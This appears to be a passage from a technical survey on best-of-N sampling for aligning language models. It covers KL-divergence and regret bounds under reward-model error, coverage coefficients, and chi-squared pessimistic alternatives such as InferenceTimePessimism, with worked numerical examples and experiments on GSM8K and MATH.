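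The required N is also impractical, since keeping δ at 0.1 for a 1,000-token response would take exp(100) draws. However, Yang and colleagues also ran numerical checks at ordinary sizes. For randomly generated models with more than 1,000 possible outputs, best-of-N stayed within 0.01 nats of the tilted policy for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outputs, the divergence stayed below 0.5 nats.

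Real language models do not choose tokens independently. Balasundaram and Rameshwar later extended the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. The transition probabilities must stay the same throughout the response, every context must be reachable from every other, and the process must not cycle with a fixed period. The reward must be a sum of terms that each depend on neighboring contexts. Under these conditions, the same conclusion holds with N = exp(δm), and the KL divergence per token vanishes. A penalty for repeated words has the required form, but the correctness of a proof does not, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. The theorem therefore gives no assurance for many of the tasks on which developers use best-of-N.

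Mroueh offers a bound for finite N. If rewards lie between −M and M, and the tilted policy is exactly log N nats from the base model, then the KL divergence of best-of-N from the tilted policy is at most

√(2π) · (M/β) · (exp(2M/β) − 1) / √N.

The inequality is valid, but it is no evidence that the two policies are close, because β also depends on N and the bound grows despite its factor of 1/√N. The tilted policy never multiplies a base-model probability by more than exp(2M/β), so it can be log N nats from the base model only if 2M/β is at least log N. Substituting this into the bound shows that it grows at least as fast as √N · log N. At N = 100 the bound is at least 57 nats, though best-of-100 is at most 3.62 nats from the base model.

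Soft best-of-N, the randomized version of the method, has a useful finite-N guarantee. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-N is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N. With N = 100, this bound is 0.014 nats at β = 0.5 and 55 nats at β = 0.1. It goes to infinity as β goes to zero, where soft best-of-N becomes ordinary best-of-N.

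### Why reward grows like the square root of KL

Both best-of-N and the tilted policy face a ceiling that depends on how the proxy reward varies among the base model's own responses. Suppose that this reward is sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ. Formally, the average of exp(t·(r̂ − mean)) is at most exp(σ²t²/2) for every t. Any bounded reward meets this condition for some σ. Mroueh derives the ceiling from standard inequalities, and it also follows from the formula for the tilted policy:

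1. Subtract the base model's average from the reward, so that a policy's average reward is its gain over the base model. The tilted policy maximizes the gain minus β·KL, and the maximum is β·log Z. So every policy satisfies gain ≤ β·KL + β·log Z.
2. Setting t = 1/β in the sub-Gaussian condition gives log Z ≤ σ²/(2β²), hence gain ≤ β·KL + σ²/(2β).
3. This holds for every β, and β = σ/√(2·KL) makes the right side smallest. The result is gain ≤ σ·√(2·KL).

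If rewards are exactly normally distributed, the tilted policy reaches this ceiling. The table compares the ceiling with the average gain of best-of-N, both in units of σ.

| N | KL divergence, in nats | Gain of best-of-N | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

For normally distributed rewards, best-of-N achieves between 91% and 94% of the possible gain. This is much better than in the model with one outstanding response, but not as good as for win rate.

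The ceiling on the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling it requires four times the divergence. Since KL grows like log N, doubling the ceiling at N = 16 takes about 4,200 draws. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm cannot raise this ceiling. It does rise if the base model produces exceptionally good responses more often, because heavier tails in the reward add a term proportional to the KL divergence.

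Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, use a similar calculation to estimate which tilted policy best-of-N resembles. They assume that rewards follow a mixture of normal distributions and describe the match as rough. For a single normal distribution, their formula gives β ≈ 0.62σ at N = 16 and 0.32σ at N = 1000. So as N grows, best-of-N moves toward tilted policies with ever weaker penalties rather than converging to one fixed tilted policy.

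### Resampling until a threshold

A simple alternative to best-of-N, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, is to draw one response at a time and return the first whose score reaches a threshold. If a single draw passes with probability w, this takes 1/w draws on average. The resulting policy is the base model restricted to passing responses, so its KL divergence from the base model is log(1/w) and its win rate against the base model is 1 − w/2.

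In the three-response model, suppose that the threshold excludes only the worst response. Then w is 0.7, the KL divergence is 0.357 nats and the win rate is 0.65. Best-of-3 has a lower KL divergence, 0.315 nats, and a higher win rate, 0.683. But the threshold takes only 1.43 draws on average, and best-of-2, which takes two, has a lower win rate, 0.626.

The same trade-off appears when draws never repeat. A threshold that takes 4 draws on average gives a win rate of 0.875 at a KL divergence of 1.39 nats. Best-of-N needs 7 draws for the same win rate, but its KL divergence is 1.09 nats. In general, best-of-N needs almost twice as many draws to match a threshold's win rate and, for large N, saves about 0.31 nats. Best-of-N weights responses smoothly by rank, while a threshold upweights a response that barely passes as much as the best one.

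The better method therefore depends on what is scarce. A developer who mainly wants correct answers per unit of computation may not care about 0.31 nats. But choosing the threshold is harder than choosing N, because a score that most responses to one prompt reach may be unattainable on another, and the program would then never stop. The number of draws also gives an estimate of the KL divergence, which is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) if the program stopped at draw M. Beirami and colleagues prove that the average of this estimate is exactly log(1/w).

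### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

If best-of-N is nearly optimal, its main drawback is that every answer requires N draws. In 2024, three groups proposed training a model whose single draws follow the best-of-N distribution π_N. This distribution has a known formula and depends on the reward model only through how it ranks answers.

Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, trains a model on both the best and the worst of N draws. One part of the objective is ordinary fine-tuning on the best responses. The other part uses the formula for π_N, which implies that log(π_N/π_ref) is higher for the best draw than for the worst by (N−1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1)) on average, whatever the reward model. Training pushes the difference between the model's own log-ratios toward this value, which is about 18 nats for N = 8. On a dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, the trained model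 had a much higher win rate than other trained models with similarly small changes in response length.

In BOND, Sessa and colleagues minimize a weighted sum of two divergences,

(1−w) · KL(π_N ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ π_N),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Minimizing the first term amounts to fine-tuning on best-of-N winners, which tends to spread probability too widely. The second amounts to reinforcement learning with the reward log u and β = 1/(N−1), which can make the responses too uniform. In a summarization experiment with N = 8, equal weights brought both divergences down, and the reward quantiles rose about as high as with the second term alone.

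This training takes a lot of compute when N is large, so BOND trains in rounds. Best-of-2 applied to a best-of-2 policy is best-of-4, and ten rounds would reach best-of-1024 if the model learned each round perfectly. The number of rounds controls how far the model moves from its starting point.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to imitate best-of-N by minimizing KL(π ‖ π_N) alone. In tests on controlled generation and summarization, best-of-N performed best. The trained model came closest to it, ahead of models trained with the usual KL-regularized objective. That ordering fits the theory, but it also shows that training loses some of the benefit.

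A later theoretical paper, *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, compares fine-tuning on good responses with learning a reward model for best-of-N, using bit strings as the responses. If the model being trained can represent the right answer, fine-tuning does better because its error depends less on response length. If it cannot, the better method depends on how that assumption fails. Best-of-N's near-optimal trade-off between win rate and KL divergence does not settle which method is better, because that result takes the reward model as given.

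### Errors in the reward used for selection

All the optimality results above assume that a policy is evaluated with the same reward that selects its responses. Suppose that in the first three-response model the reward model makes one mistake, ranking the worst response highest. By the true ranking, the quantile scores of the three responses are 0.25, 0.7 and 0.05. Best-of-4 then has a true win rate of 0.473, and the tilted policy with the same KL divergence has 0.417, even though the tilted policy scored higher under the reward model. Both are worse than the base model, whose win rate is 0.5.

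The KL divergence can't reveal this, since it is 0.445 nats whether or not the ranking is right. Relying on ranks doesn't protect best-of-N when the ranking is wrong, although in this example the damage is limited because best-of-N favors the top response less strongly.

Some guarantees still hold if the errors are small everywhere. When the proxy and true rewards differ by at most ε on every response, Mroueh shows that the mismatch changes the gain from best-of-N by at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the best-of-N policy and the base model, and so by at most 2ε. This condition has to hold even for responses that the base model almost never produces, which a reward model has had little chance to learn to score. A bound on the average error is more realistic, but the regret of best-of-N then also depends on coverage.

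## The case that best-of-N falls short when the reward model has errors

Rewards in this section range from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues proved in their 2025 paper that when a reward model has mean squared error ε² on the base model's responses, no algorithm can guarantee a regret much below √(C·ε²), where C is the comparator's coverage coefficient. They also proved that best-of-N, even with a well-chosen N, guarantees only a regret of about (C·ε²)^(1/3), which is larger whenever C·ε² is below 1. The difference nearly disappears when the comparator's uniform coverage coefficient, C∞, is about as small as C.

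### A limit on every algorithm

Suppose a base model has ten equally likely responses, and the reward model scores them all at 0. Nine have a true reward of 0, but the tenth has a true reward of √10·ε. The reward model's mean squared error is (1/10)·10ε² = ε². A comparator that always returns the tenth response has C = 10 and an expected true reward of √(10·ε²).

An algorithm cannot distinguish the good response from the other nine, however many samples it draws. Whatever rule it follows, it returns at least one of the ten responses with probability 1/10 or less. If that response is the good one, the regret is at least 0.9·√(10·ε²), or 0.028 when ε = 0.01.

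Coverage matters because errors on rare responses add little to ε². An error of size Δ on a response with base probability p adds only p·Δ², so Δ can be as large as ε/√p. If the comparator always gives that response, C = 1/p and the error can reach √(C·ε²).

Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any base model, any algorithm and any C from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows, there is a problem on which the regret is at least ¼·√(C·ε²). Their proof sets the proxy reward to 0 everywhere, then raises the true reward of responses that the comparator returns more often than the algorithm does and lowers the true reward of the others, sometimes below 0. The ten-response example avoids negative rewards. More computation cannot lower this bound. Halving it requires a reward model with half the ε or a base model for which C is a quarter as large.

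The limit is lower if the algorithm may submit several answers. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, study problems with one correct answer, where the algorithm submits k responses and only the best one counts. They find a limit of order √(C·ε²/k), plus the reward model's error on the correct answer. For all k submissions to be wrong, the reward model has to overrate k wrong answers instead of one, and each of those errors adds to ε².

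### A bound on the regret of best-of-N

Huang and colleagues bound the regret of best-of-N by comparing it with a hypothetical procedure that uses the same N draws to imitate the comparator policy, π*. Nobody could run this procedure, because it requires knowing π*, but it connects best-of-N to π*.

1. **Cap the comparator.** Choose a number M. Wherever π*(y) exceeds M·π_ref(y), reduce it to M·π_ref(y). The average of π*/π_ref over the comparator's responses is C, so by Markov's inequality the ratio exceeds M with probability at most C/M. The cap therefore removes at most C/M of the comparator's probability.
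2. **Imitate what remains.** Go through the N draws and accept each response y with probability π*(y)/(M·π_ref(y)), or with certainty if that number is above 1. The first accepted response follows the capped comparator, rescaled to sum to one. Each draw has a chance of about 1/M of acceptance, so the chance that all N fail is roughly exp(−N/M). Setting M to N divided by a multiple of log(1/ε) makes this chance about ε. The imitation's true reward is then lower than the comparator's by at most about C·log(1/ε)/N.
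3. **Compare proxy rewards.** The imitation returns one of the N draws, and best-of-N returns the draw with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-N therefore has at least as high a proxy reward as the imitation.
4. **Allow for reward errors.** The imitation's responses are distributed much like the comparator's, so by the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the reward model underrates them by at most about √(C·ε²) on average. The N-fold limit keeps best-of-N's own coverage coefficient at N or below, so the reward model overrates its responses by at most √(N·ε²) on average.

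Adding these up gives, apart from constant factors,

regret of best-of-N ≤ C·log(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²).

The bound requires N to be at least of order C·log(1/ε), which makes the imitation error small enough to absorb into √(N·ε²). As N grows, the term for missing good responses, C·log(1/ε)/N, shrinks, while the term for reward errors, √(N·ε²), grows.

The imitation argument builds on Block and Polyanskiy's *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023). Some cap is unavoidable, because a method that returns one of N draws cannot reproduce any of the comparator's probability above N·π_ref(y).

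### An example with C = 10 and ε = 0.01

Without the constants and the logarithm, the bound is C/N + √(N·ε²). The table gives its value for several choices of N.

| N | Missing good responses, C/N | Reward errors, √(N·ε²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.200 | 0.071 | 0.271 |
| 159 | 0.063 | 0.126 | 0.189 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.316 | 0.326 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.001 |

The sum is smallest at N = (2C/ε)^(2/3), which is about 159. The bound is then about 0.19, while √(C·ε²) is about 0.03. At N = 10,000 the bound is at least 1, which makes it useless because regret can't exceed 1.

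These numbers are for comparing rates, not for predicting the regret of a real system. Restoring the constants and the logarithm from the proof makes the best N about 770 and the bound about 0.49.

In general, the smallest value of C/N + √(N·ε²) is about 1.9·(C·ε²)^(1/3). Improving the reward model therefore lowers the bound for best-of-N more slowly than it lowers the limit for all algorithms. If ε falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the limit for all algorithms falls tenfold, to about 0.003. The bound for best-of-N falls only 4.6-fold, to about 0.04, and reaching it takes about 740 draws.

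### Problems on which best-of-N does badly

An upper bound alone does not show that best-of-N is worse than other methods, since a better proof might give a smaller bound. Huang and colleagues therefore construct problems on which the regret is this large.

One of their constructions has three responses. With C = 10, ε = 0.01 and a target of N = 1000, it looks like this:

| Response | Base model | Proxy reward | True reward |
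|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8995 | 0 | 0 |
| Best | 0.1 | 0.978 | 1 |
| Overrated | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.684 |

The comparator always returns the best response. The reward model is slightly wrong about that response and badly wrong about the overrated one, but the overrated one is so rare that the mean squared error is only 0.0001. Best-of-1000 draws the overrated response 39% of the time and returns it whenever it is drawn, for a regret of about 0.12. With 10,000 draws, the overrated response is almost always in the sample, and the regret rises to 0.31.

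For each N, Huang and colleagues give the overrated response a base probability of 1/(2N) and make the error on it as large as ε² allows. Regret is then of order √(N·ε²) until it reaches a constant, so the bound's growth with N is real. But the problem in the table is hard only for large N. With 60 draws, best-of-N usually finds the best response and rarely draws the overrated one, and its regret is about 0.011. This can be below √(C·ε²) because that limit applies to the worst problem with a given C and ε.

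A small N can cause regret even when the reward model is perfect. Suppose the base model gives an excellent response with probability q², and the comparator gives it with probability q and otherwise behaves like the base model. The excellent response has true reward 1, and every other response has true reward 0. C is just under 2, so coverage looks very good. Yet N draws contain the excellent response with probability at most N·q², so any method that returns one of them has regret at least q − N·q². For every N up to 1/(2q), this is at least q/2.

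These two kinds of problem explain the exponent 2/3. Let N₀ = ε^(−2/3). In the problem with the rare excellent response, setting q = 1/(2N₀) gives every N up to N₀ a regret of at least ε^(2/3)/4. In the problem with the overrated response, setting C = 2 and using N₀ as the target gives every N from N₀ upward a regret of at least 0.39·ε^(2/3). Whatever N a developer picks, the regret is therefore at least ε^(2/3)/4 on one of the two problems, although √(C·ε²) is at most 1.4·ε on both. For ε = 0.000001, the regret is at least 0.000025, while √(C·ε²) is at most about 0.0000014.

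Huang and colleagues prove the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, with a more elaborate construction. For every N, there is a problem with a nearly constant C on which best-of-N has regret of order ε^(2/3). The problem may depend on N, so the theorem shows that C and ε alone are not enough to choose a good N. It does not give a single problem on which every N fails, and a developer who could tell the two problems above apart could choose a suitable N for each. The lower bound is still meaningful because an algorithm that penalizes chi-squared divergence from the base model attains regret of order √(C·ε²) with a penalty set from C and ε alone.

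### A stronger guarantee when C∞ is small

The guarantee improves if the comparator never multiplies a response's base probability by more than a modest factor. In the proof, one can then set the cap M equal to C∞, and capping removes nothing. The imitation fails only if it accepts none of the N draws, which has probability at most exp(−N/C∞). For N of at least C∞, the bound becomes, apart from constants,

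regret of best-of-N ≤ exp(−N/C∞) + √(N·ε²).

The regret from missing good responses now falls exponentially with N instead of like 1/N, so N can stay small enough to limit the harm from reward errors. Setting N to C∞·log(1/ε) gives a regret of order √(C∞·ε²·log(1/ε)). With C∞ = 10 and ε = 0.01, N is about 46 and the bound is 0.01 + 0.068, or about 0.08. The bound that uses only C was 0.19, even with its logarithmic factor left out. If C and C∞ are equal, the regret of best-of-N is within a logarithmic factor of the limit for all algorithms.

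The choice of N matters even when C∞ is small. The comparator in the three-response problem above always gives one response, so C and C∞ are both 10, and regret still rises with N. Di and colleagues find the same pattern when there is a single correct answer. On their hard problems, best-of-N has constant regret if N is at most C, because it too often misses the correct answer. When N is larger than C, its regret is at least of order √(N·ε²/k), up to a constant ceiling. They leave open whether best-of-N with a well-chosen N can match the limit's dependence on k.

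### Right-or-wrong rewards

The favorable case includes tasks where every response is either right or wrong. If the base model is right with probability p, a natural comparator samples from it until a right response appears. This multiplies the probability of every right response by 1/p, so C = C∞ = 1/p.

In the Ramaphosa example, the two right responses have base probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, so this comparator returns them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Each is 2.5 times its base probability, so C = C∞ = 2.5. The comparator used earlier, with C ≈ 3.33 and C∞ = 5, was equally accurate but gave the rarer response more probability than accuracy required.

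There is a further reason why right-or-wrong rewards help, and it applies even to comparators that are only sometimes right:

- To rank a wrong response above a right one, the reward model must misjudge at least one of them by 1/2 or more.
- Responses with such large errors have a combined base probability of at most 4ε², since otherwise the mean squared error would exceed ε².
- Best-of-N therefore returns a wrong response with a proxy reward of 1/2 or more with probability at most 4N·ε².

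The regret from reward errors is then of order N·ε² instead of √(N·ε²), which is much smaller when N·ε² is small. Balancing N·ε² against C/N gives a regret of order √(C·ε²), up to a logarithm. So the problem with the rare excellent response, which has right-or-wrong rewards, does not by itself show that best-of-N is suboptimal. The argument also needs a problem like the one with the overrated response, whose true reward is only a little below the best.

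Huang and colleagues ran their main experiments on GSM8K, MATH and parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and marked each answer right or wrong. They suspect this right-or-wrong marking is why best-of-N with a well-chosen N did about as well as their own algorithm. They expect a larger difference between the two methods if the true reward also depends on whether the steps of a proof are correct, but they did not test this.

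### Why C∞ can be much larger than C

Outside right-or-wrong tasks, responses that the comparator seldom returns can make C∞ exponentially larger than C.

In their construction for the ε^(2/3) rate, Huang and colleagues number the responses 1, 2, 3, ... and give response i a base probability of 3/4^i. The comparator gives it probability 1/2^i up to some cutoff I, and beyond the cutoff multiplies the base probability by 2^I. Up to the cutoff, the ratio π*/π_ref doubles with each response while the comparator's probability halves, so each response adds the same amount, 1/3, to C. This gives C = 1 + I/3 and C∞ = 2^I. With I = 20, C is about 7.7 and C∞ is about a million. A guarantee that requires N ≥ C∞ is then useless at ε = 0.01, because √(N·ε²) would be at least about 10.

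Huang and colleagues consider this construction relevant to language models, which also assign probabilities by exponentiating scores. Length can similarly make C∞ much larger than C. Suppose a response consists of 100 independent choices between two tokens. The base model picks each token with probability 0.5, and the comparator picks the better one with probability 0.6. Each choice multiplies C by 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04 and C∞ by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. For the whole response, C is about 50 and C∞ is about 83 million. The response that determines C∞ has the better token in all 100 positions, and the comparator almost never produces it.

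C can also overstate how many draws best-of-N needs. In this example, the bound C/M allows the ratio to exceed 1,000 on up to 5% of the comparator's responses, but the actual figure is about 0.5%. The coverage profile gives, for every M, the probability that a response from the comparator has a ratio of at least M. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. Huang and colleagues also state a version of their upper bound that uses the probability removed by the cap directly, and they derive the bounds with C and C∞ from the same argument.

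### What the theorems leave out

The lower bounds apply to the worst problem with a given C and ε, and a particular prompt may be much easier. Di and colleagues leave lower bounds that adapt to the individual problem for future work. Until someone proves such bounds, the theorems limit what can be guaranteed from C and ε, but they are little help in estimating how often best-of-N fails in practice.

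The mean squared error is also a rough measure of how much a reward model's errors can hurt best-of-N. Because best-of-N uses only the ranking, a reward model that scores every response 0.3 too low produces the same choices as a perfect one, although ε = 0.3. Sriraman and Block make a similar point about multiplying all scores by a positive constant. They also object that the hard problems depend on large reward errors on rare responses. They reach a different conclusion when they use win rate instead of true reward.

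Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be conservative, and one of their measurements illustrates this. They generated about 20,000 responses to a GSM8K problem with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and scored them with several reward models. With ArmoRM, the best of these, the highest-scoring right response scored above every wrong one. Best-of-N would therefore select a right answer on that prompt as N grew, even though ArmoRM made errors elsewhere. This example covers only one prompt, but it shows that the location of the errors can matter more than their average size.

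Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, criticize the analysis for focusing on the average reward error and ignoring the tail of the proxy rewards, which is the distribution of the highest scores. They argue that best-of-N can do well when this tail is light, but that a more cautious rule is better when it is heavy and the extreme scores are unreliable. Two reward models with the same ε can therefore need different selection rules.

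The best guarantee for best-of-N requires an N that depends on both C and ε. A developer seldom knows either, and both can change from prompt to prompt. Moderate errors in N do limited harm. In the example with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, choosing an N three times too small raises the simplified bound from 0.19 to 0.26, and choosing one three times too large raises it to 0.24. But a single N for all prompts can be wrong by much more than that. If ε is 0.01 for two prompts but C is 10 for the first and 10,000 for the second, the simplified formula gives about 159 draws for the first and 15,900 for the second. The bound for the second prompt is above 1 at every N, so it provides no guarantee for that prompt.

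## A pessimistic alternative: chi-squared regularization at inference time

With rewards again between 0 and 1, InferenceTimePessimism, an algorithm from the 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues, attains the regret limit of order √(C·ε²) that best-of-N can miss. It draws N responses, as best-of-N does, but chooses among them to approximate the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. In experiments it avoided best-of-N's losses at large N with a weak reward model, but it seldom did better than best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

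### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

The earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bound holds for any policy. The reward model's average absolute error on the policy's responses is at most √(C·ε²), where C is now that policy's own coverage coefficient. The chi-squared penalty is β·(C − 1)/2, so it limits C and therefore the bound on this error. A KL penalty limits the average log-ratio, which can stay small while C becomes very large.

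Suppose the base model gives a worthless response with probability one in a million. The reward model gives that response a score of 1 and scores every other response correctly, so ε² is 0.000001. Suppose another policy returns the worthless response 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its KL divergence from the base model is only 1.06 nats, slightly less than that of best-of-7 without repeats, but its coverage coefficient C is about 10,000. The bound √(C·ε²) is then about 0.1, which is also how much the reward model overrates this policy on average.

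A larger β in the KL penalty would make the worthless response rarer, but it would also hold back the good ones. Here is a problem on which no β works:

| Response | Base model | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.899999 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overrated | 0.000001 | 1 | 0 |

The comparator always returns the good response, so C = 10 and √(C·ε²) is about 0.003. If β is small enough for the tilted policy to return the good response more often than the ordinary one, the factor exp(1/β) makes the overrated response more common than either. For any β, the tilted policy returns the good response at most 24% of the time, and its regret is at least 0.076. With a chi-squared penalty and β = 0.005, the optimal policy returns the good response more than 99.9% of the time, and its regret is about 0.00002.

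Best-of-50 also does well on this problem, with a regret of about 0.0005. The example therefore counts against the tilted policy but not against best-of-N, which can multiply a rare response's probability by at most N, rather than by millions.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

The chi-squared penalty was first used with language models as a training method. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) modified direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without fitting a separate reward model. DPO treats β·log z as a response's implied reward, where z is the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the base model. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, adds a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty, which changes log z to z + log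 z.

This changes one line of code but has a large effect on rare responses. If β is 0.1 and the training data imply that one response should have a reward 1 higher than another whose probability has not changed, DPO has to multiply the first response's probability by about 22,000. With the extra term, a factor of about 8.8 is enough.

The 2024 paper proves that the amount of preference data the method needs depends on the coverage coefficient of the comparator alone. Methods without pessimism typically need an amount that depends on the worst coverage coefficient among all the policies the model could learn, including bad ones that the data hardly cover. The proof assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. For general preferences, the paper shows that no algorithm can have such a guarantee.

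Later work on DPO also proves guarantees of this kind. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds numerical ratings to the preference pairs and proves one for a version with a mixed chi-squared and KL penalty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proves one for finitely many prompts and responses, using a method that does not require knowing which policy produced the training responses.

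### From penalty to algorithm

InferenceTimePessimism applies the chi-squared penalty without training anything. For a fixed prompt, the target is the policy that maximizes

E_π[r̂(y)] − β · (C_π − 1)/2,

where C_π is the policy's coverage coefficient. Write w(y) for the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The objective is then the average of r̂·w − β·(w − 1)²/2 over the base model's responses, and the average of w must be 1. Setting the derivative with respect to w equal to a constant makes w a linear function of the reward, and w can't be negative. The solution is

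π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β),

where the threshold λ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below λ get no probability. Above λ, the weight rises in a straight line, whereas the tilted policy's weight rises exponentially.

The algorithm approximates this policy in four steps:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ at which the weights max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) average to 1 over the N draws.
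3. Compute M = (1 − λ)/β, the largest weight that any response could have.
4. Go through a set of draws and accept each response with probability equal to its weight divided by M. Return the first one accepted.

The theoretical version uses fresh draws in step 4 and returns one extra draw if it rejects all of them. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the draws from step 1 and fell back on best-of-N if step 4 accepted nothing.

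For five draws with scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and β = 0.2, we can find λ by first assuming that all five responses have positive weight. Their average score is 0.54, so λ would be 0.54 − 0.2 = 0.34. But the lowest score is below 0.34, so that response must have weight zero. For the other four, the condition becomes (2.5 − 4λ)/0.2 = 5, which gives λ = 0.375. All four scores are above 0.375, so this λ is correct. In general, finding λ takes one sort and one pass through the scores.

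M is (1 − 0.375)/0.2 = 3.125. The last column below assumes that the base model gives only these five responses, each equally often.

| Score | Weight | Chance of acceptance | Share of returned responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 1.625 | 0.52 | 0.325 |
| 0.9 | 2.625 | 0.84 | 0.525 |

Best-of-N would always return the response that scored 0.9, which would give a coverage coefficient C of 5. The chi-squared policy returns that response about half the time, with an average proxy reward of 0.77 and a C of 1.99.

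The value of β determines how close the procedure is to best-of-N. With these five scores, any β of 0.04 or less puts all the weight on the top response, and any β above 0.34 gives every response some weight.

Like best-of-N, the algorithm needs only samples and scores, so it works when the base model's probabilities are hidden. But its output depends on the scores' numerical values, not just their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a β tuned for one reward model may not suit another.

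### How it limits reward hacking

The algorithm is pessimistic because no weight can exceed 1 + 1/β. It never estimates how rare a response is or whether its score is trustworthy. Best-of-1000 returned the worthless response, which has base probability 0.001, about 63% of the time. With β = 0.2, no weight can exceed 6, so the chi-squared policy returns that response at most 0.6% of the time.

The linear weights matter too. In the previous section's problem with an overrated response, that response scored 1 and the best response scored 0.978. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, not the size of the gap, and best-of-1000 multiplies the overrated response's probability by almost 800. With β = 0.0032, the chi-squared policy multiplies that probability by about 17 and the best response's by 9.9. Its regret is about 0.003, compared with 0.12 for best-of-1000 and about 0.011 for best-of-N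 at the best N.

### The regret guarantee

For the exact chi-squared policy, a short argument bounds the regret against any comparator with coverage coefficient C:

1. The reward model underrates the comparator by at most √(C·ε²) on average.
2. The chi-squared policy maximizes the penalized objective, so its average proxy reward is below the comparator's by at most β·(C − C_π)/2.
3. The reward model overrates the chi-squared policy by at most √(C_π·ε²). Since the geometric mean of two numbers is at most their average, this is no more than β·C_π/2 + ε²/(2β).

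When we add these up, the terms with C_π cancel:

regret ≤ √(C·ε²) + β·C/2 + ε²/(2β).

The cancellation is the main benefit of the penalty. However far the policy moves from the base model, the penalty already accounts for the reward errors that the policy might exploit. The second term is the loss from too much caution and grows with β, while the third is the loss from too little caution.

The two terms are equal at β = ε/√C, which makes the bound 2·√(C·ε²). This bound matches the limit for all algorithms up to a constant factor. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, β is about 0.0032 and the bound is 0.063. The simplified bound for best-of-N on such problems was 0.19, or 0.49 with its constants restored.

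Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that the sampled version has the same guarantee, with larger constants, if N is at least of order (1/β)·log(1/(β·ε)). With the best β, this is about √C/ε draws, ignoring the logarithm. In the example, the better guarantee takes roughly 3,300 draws times a constant, compared with the 159 that the simplified formula recommended for best-of-N.

The paper proves that, with fewer than about 1/ε draws, every algorithm has a regret of order 1/N on some problem where C is nearly constant. In the previous section's problem with the rare excellent response, for example, any method that returns one of N draws has a regret of at least 1/(4N) when q = 1/(2N). Reducing this regret to order ε takes about 1/ε draws.

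### What happens as N grows

In best-of-N, N sets both the amount of computation and how strongly the proxy reward is optimized. InferenceTimePessimism uses a separate parameter, β, to control the strength of optimization. With β fixed, extra draws make the estimate of λ more accurate and reduce the chance that step 4 rejects everything. They do not shift the choice further toward extreme scores, because the target policy stays the same.

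The regret bound for a given β therefore holds at every sufficiently large N, so the algorithm's performance can't drop below a fixed floor. The bound for best-of-N gives no such floor, since its second term, √(N·ε²), grows with N. Huang and colleagues call the property scaling-monotonic, which is slightly misleading because accuracy can still fall as N grows if it starts above the floor.

### Sampling the KL-tilted policy costs far more

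Rejection sampling from the tilted policy can take about exp(1/β) draws on average, or 22,000 at β = 0.1. Sampling from the chi-squared policy takes at most about 1 + 1/β draws on average, or 11 at the same β. At β = 0.0032, these figures rise to about 10¹³⁷ and 320.

These figures apply to rejection sampling of complete responses. Methods that steer generation partway through can need fewer queries to the base model. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports matching rejection sampling with 12.5 times fewer queries, and best-of-N with 7 times fewer. A large constant-factor reduction helps at moderate values of β, but it would still leave a number like 10¹³⁷ far too high to be practical.

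### The original experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K, the college mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU, and 512 competition problems from MATH. The base models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 3B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3-Mini and Phi-3-Small. The reward models were OASST (1.4 billion parameters), Gemma-RM (2 billion), Llama-RM (3 billion) and ArmoRM, the largest. For each prompt, the researchers generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew random subsets from them.

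The main comparison used N = 8192. The table gives GSM8K results with the weakest and the strongest reward model. Each number is the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model's accuracy, so a rise from 50% to 55% would count as 10. The standard errors are between 0.8 and 2.

| Base model | OASST, pessimism | OASST, best-of-N | ArmoRM, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
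| Phi-3-Mini | +0.9 | −5.6 | +12.4 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.3 | −3.1 | +4.8 | +5.9 |
| Llama 3 3B | +5.2 | −4.4 | +29.7 | +30.5 |
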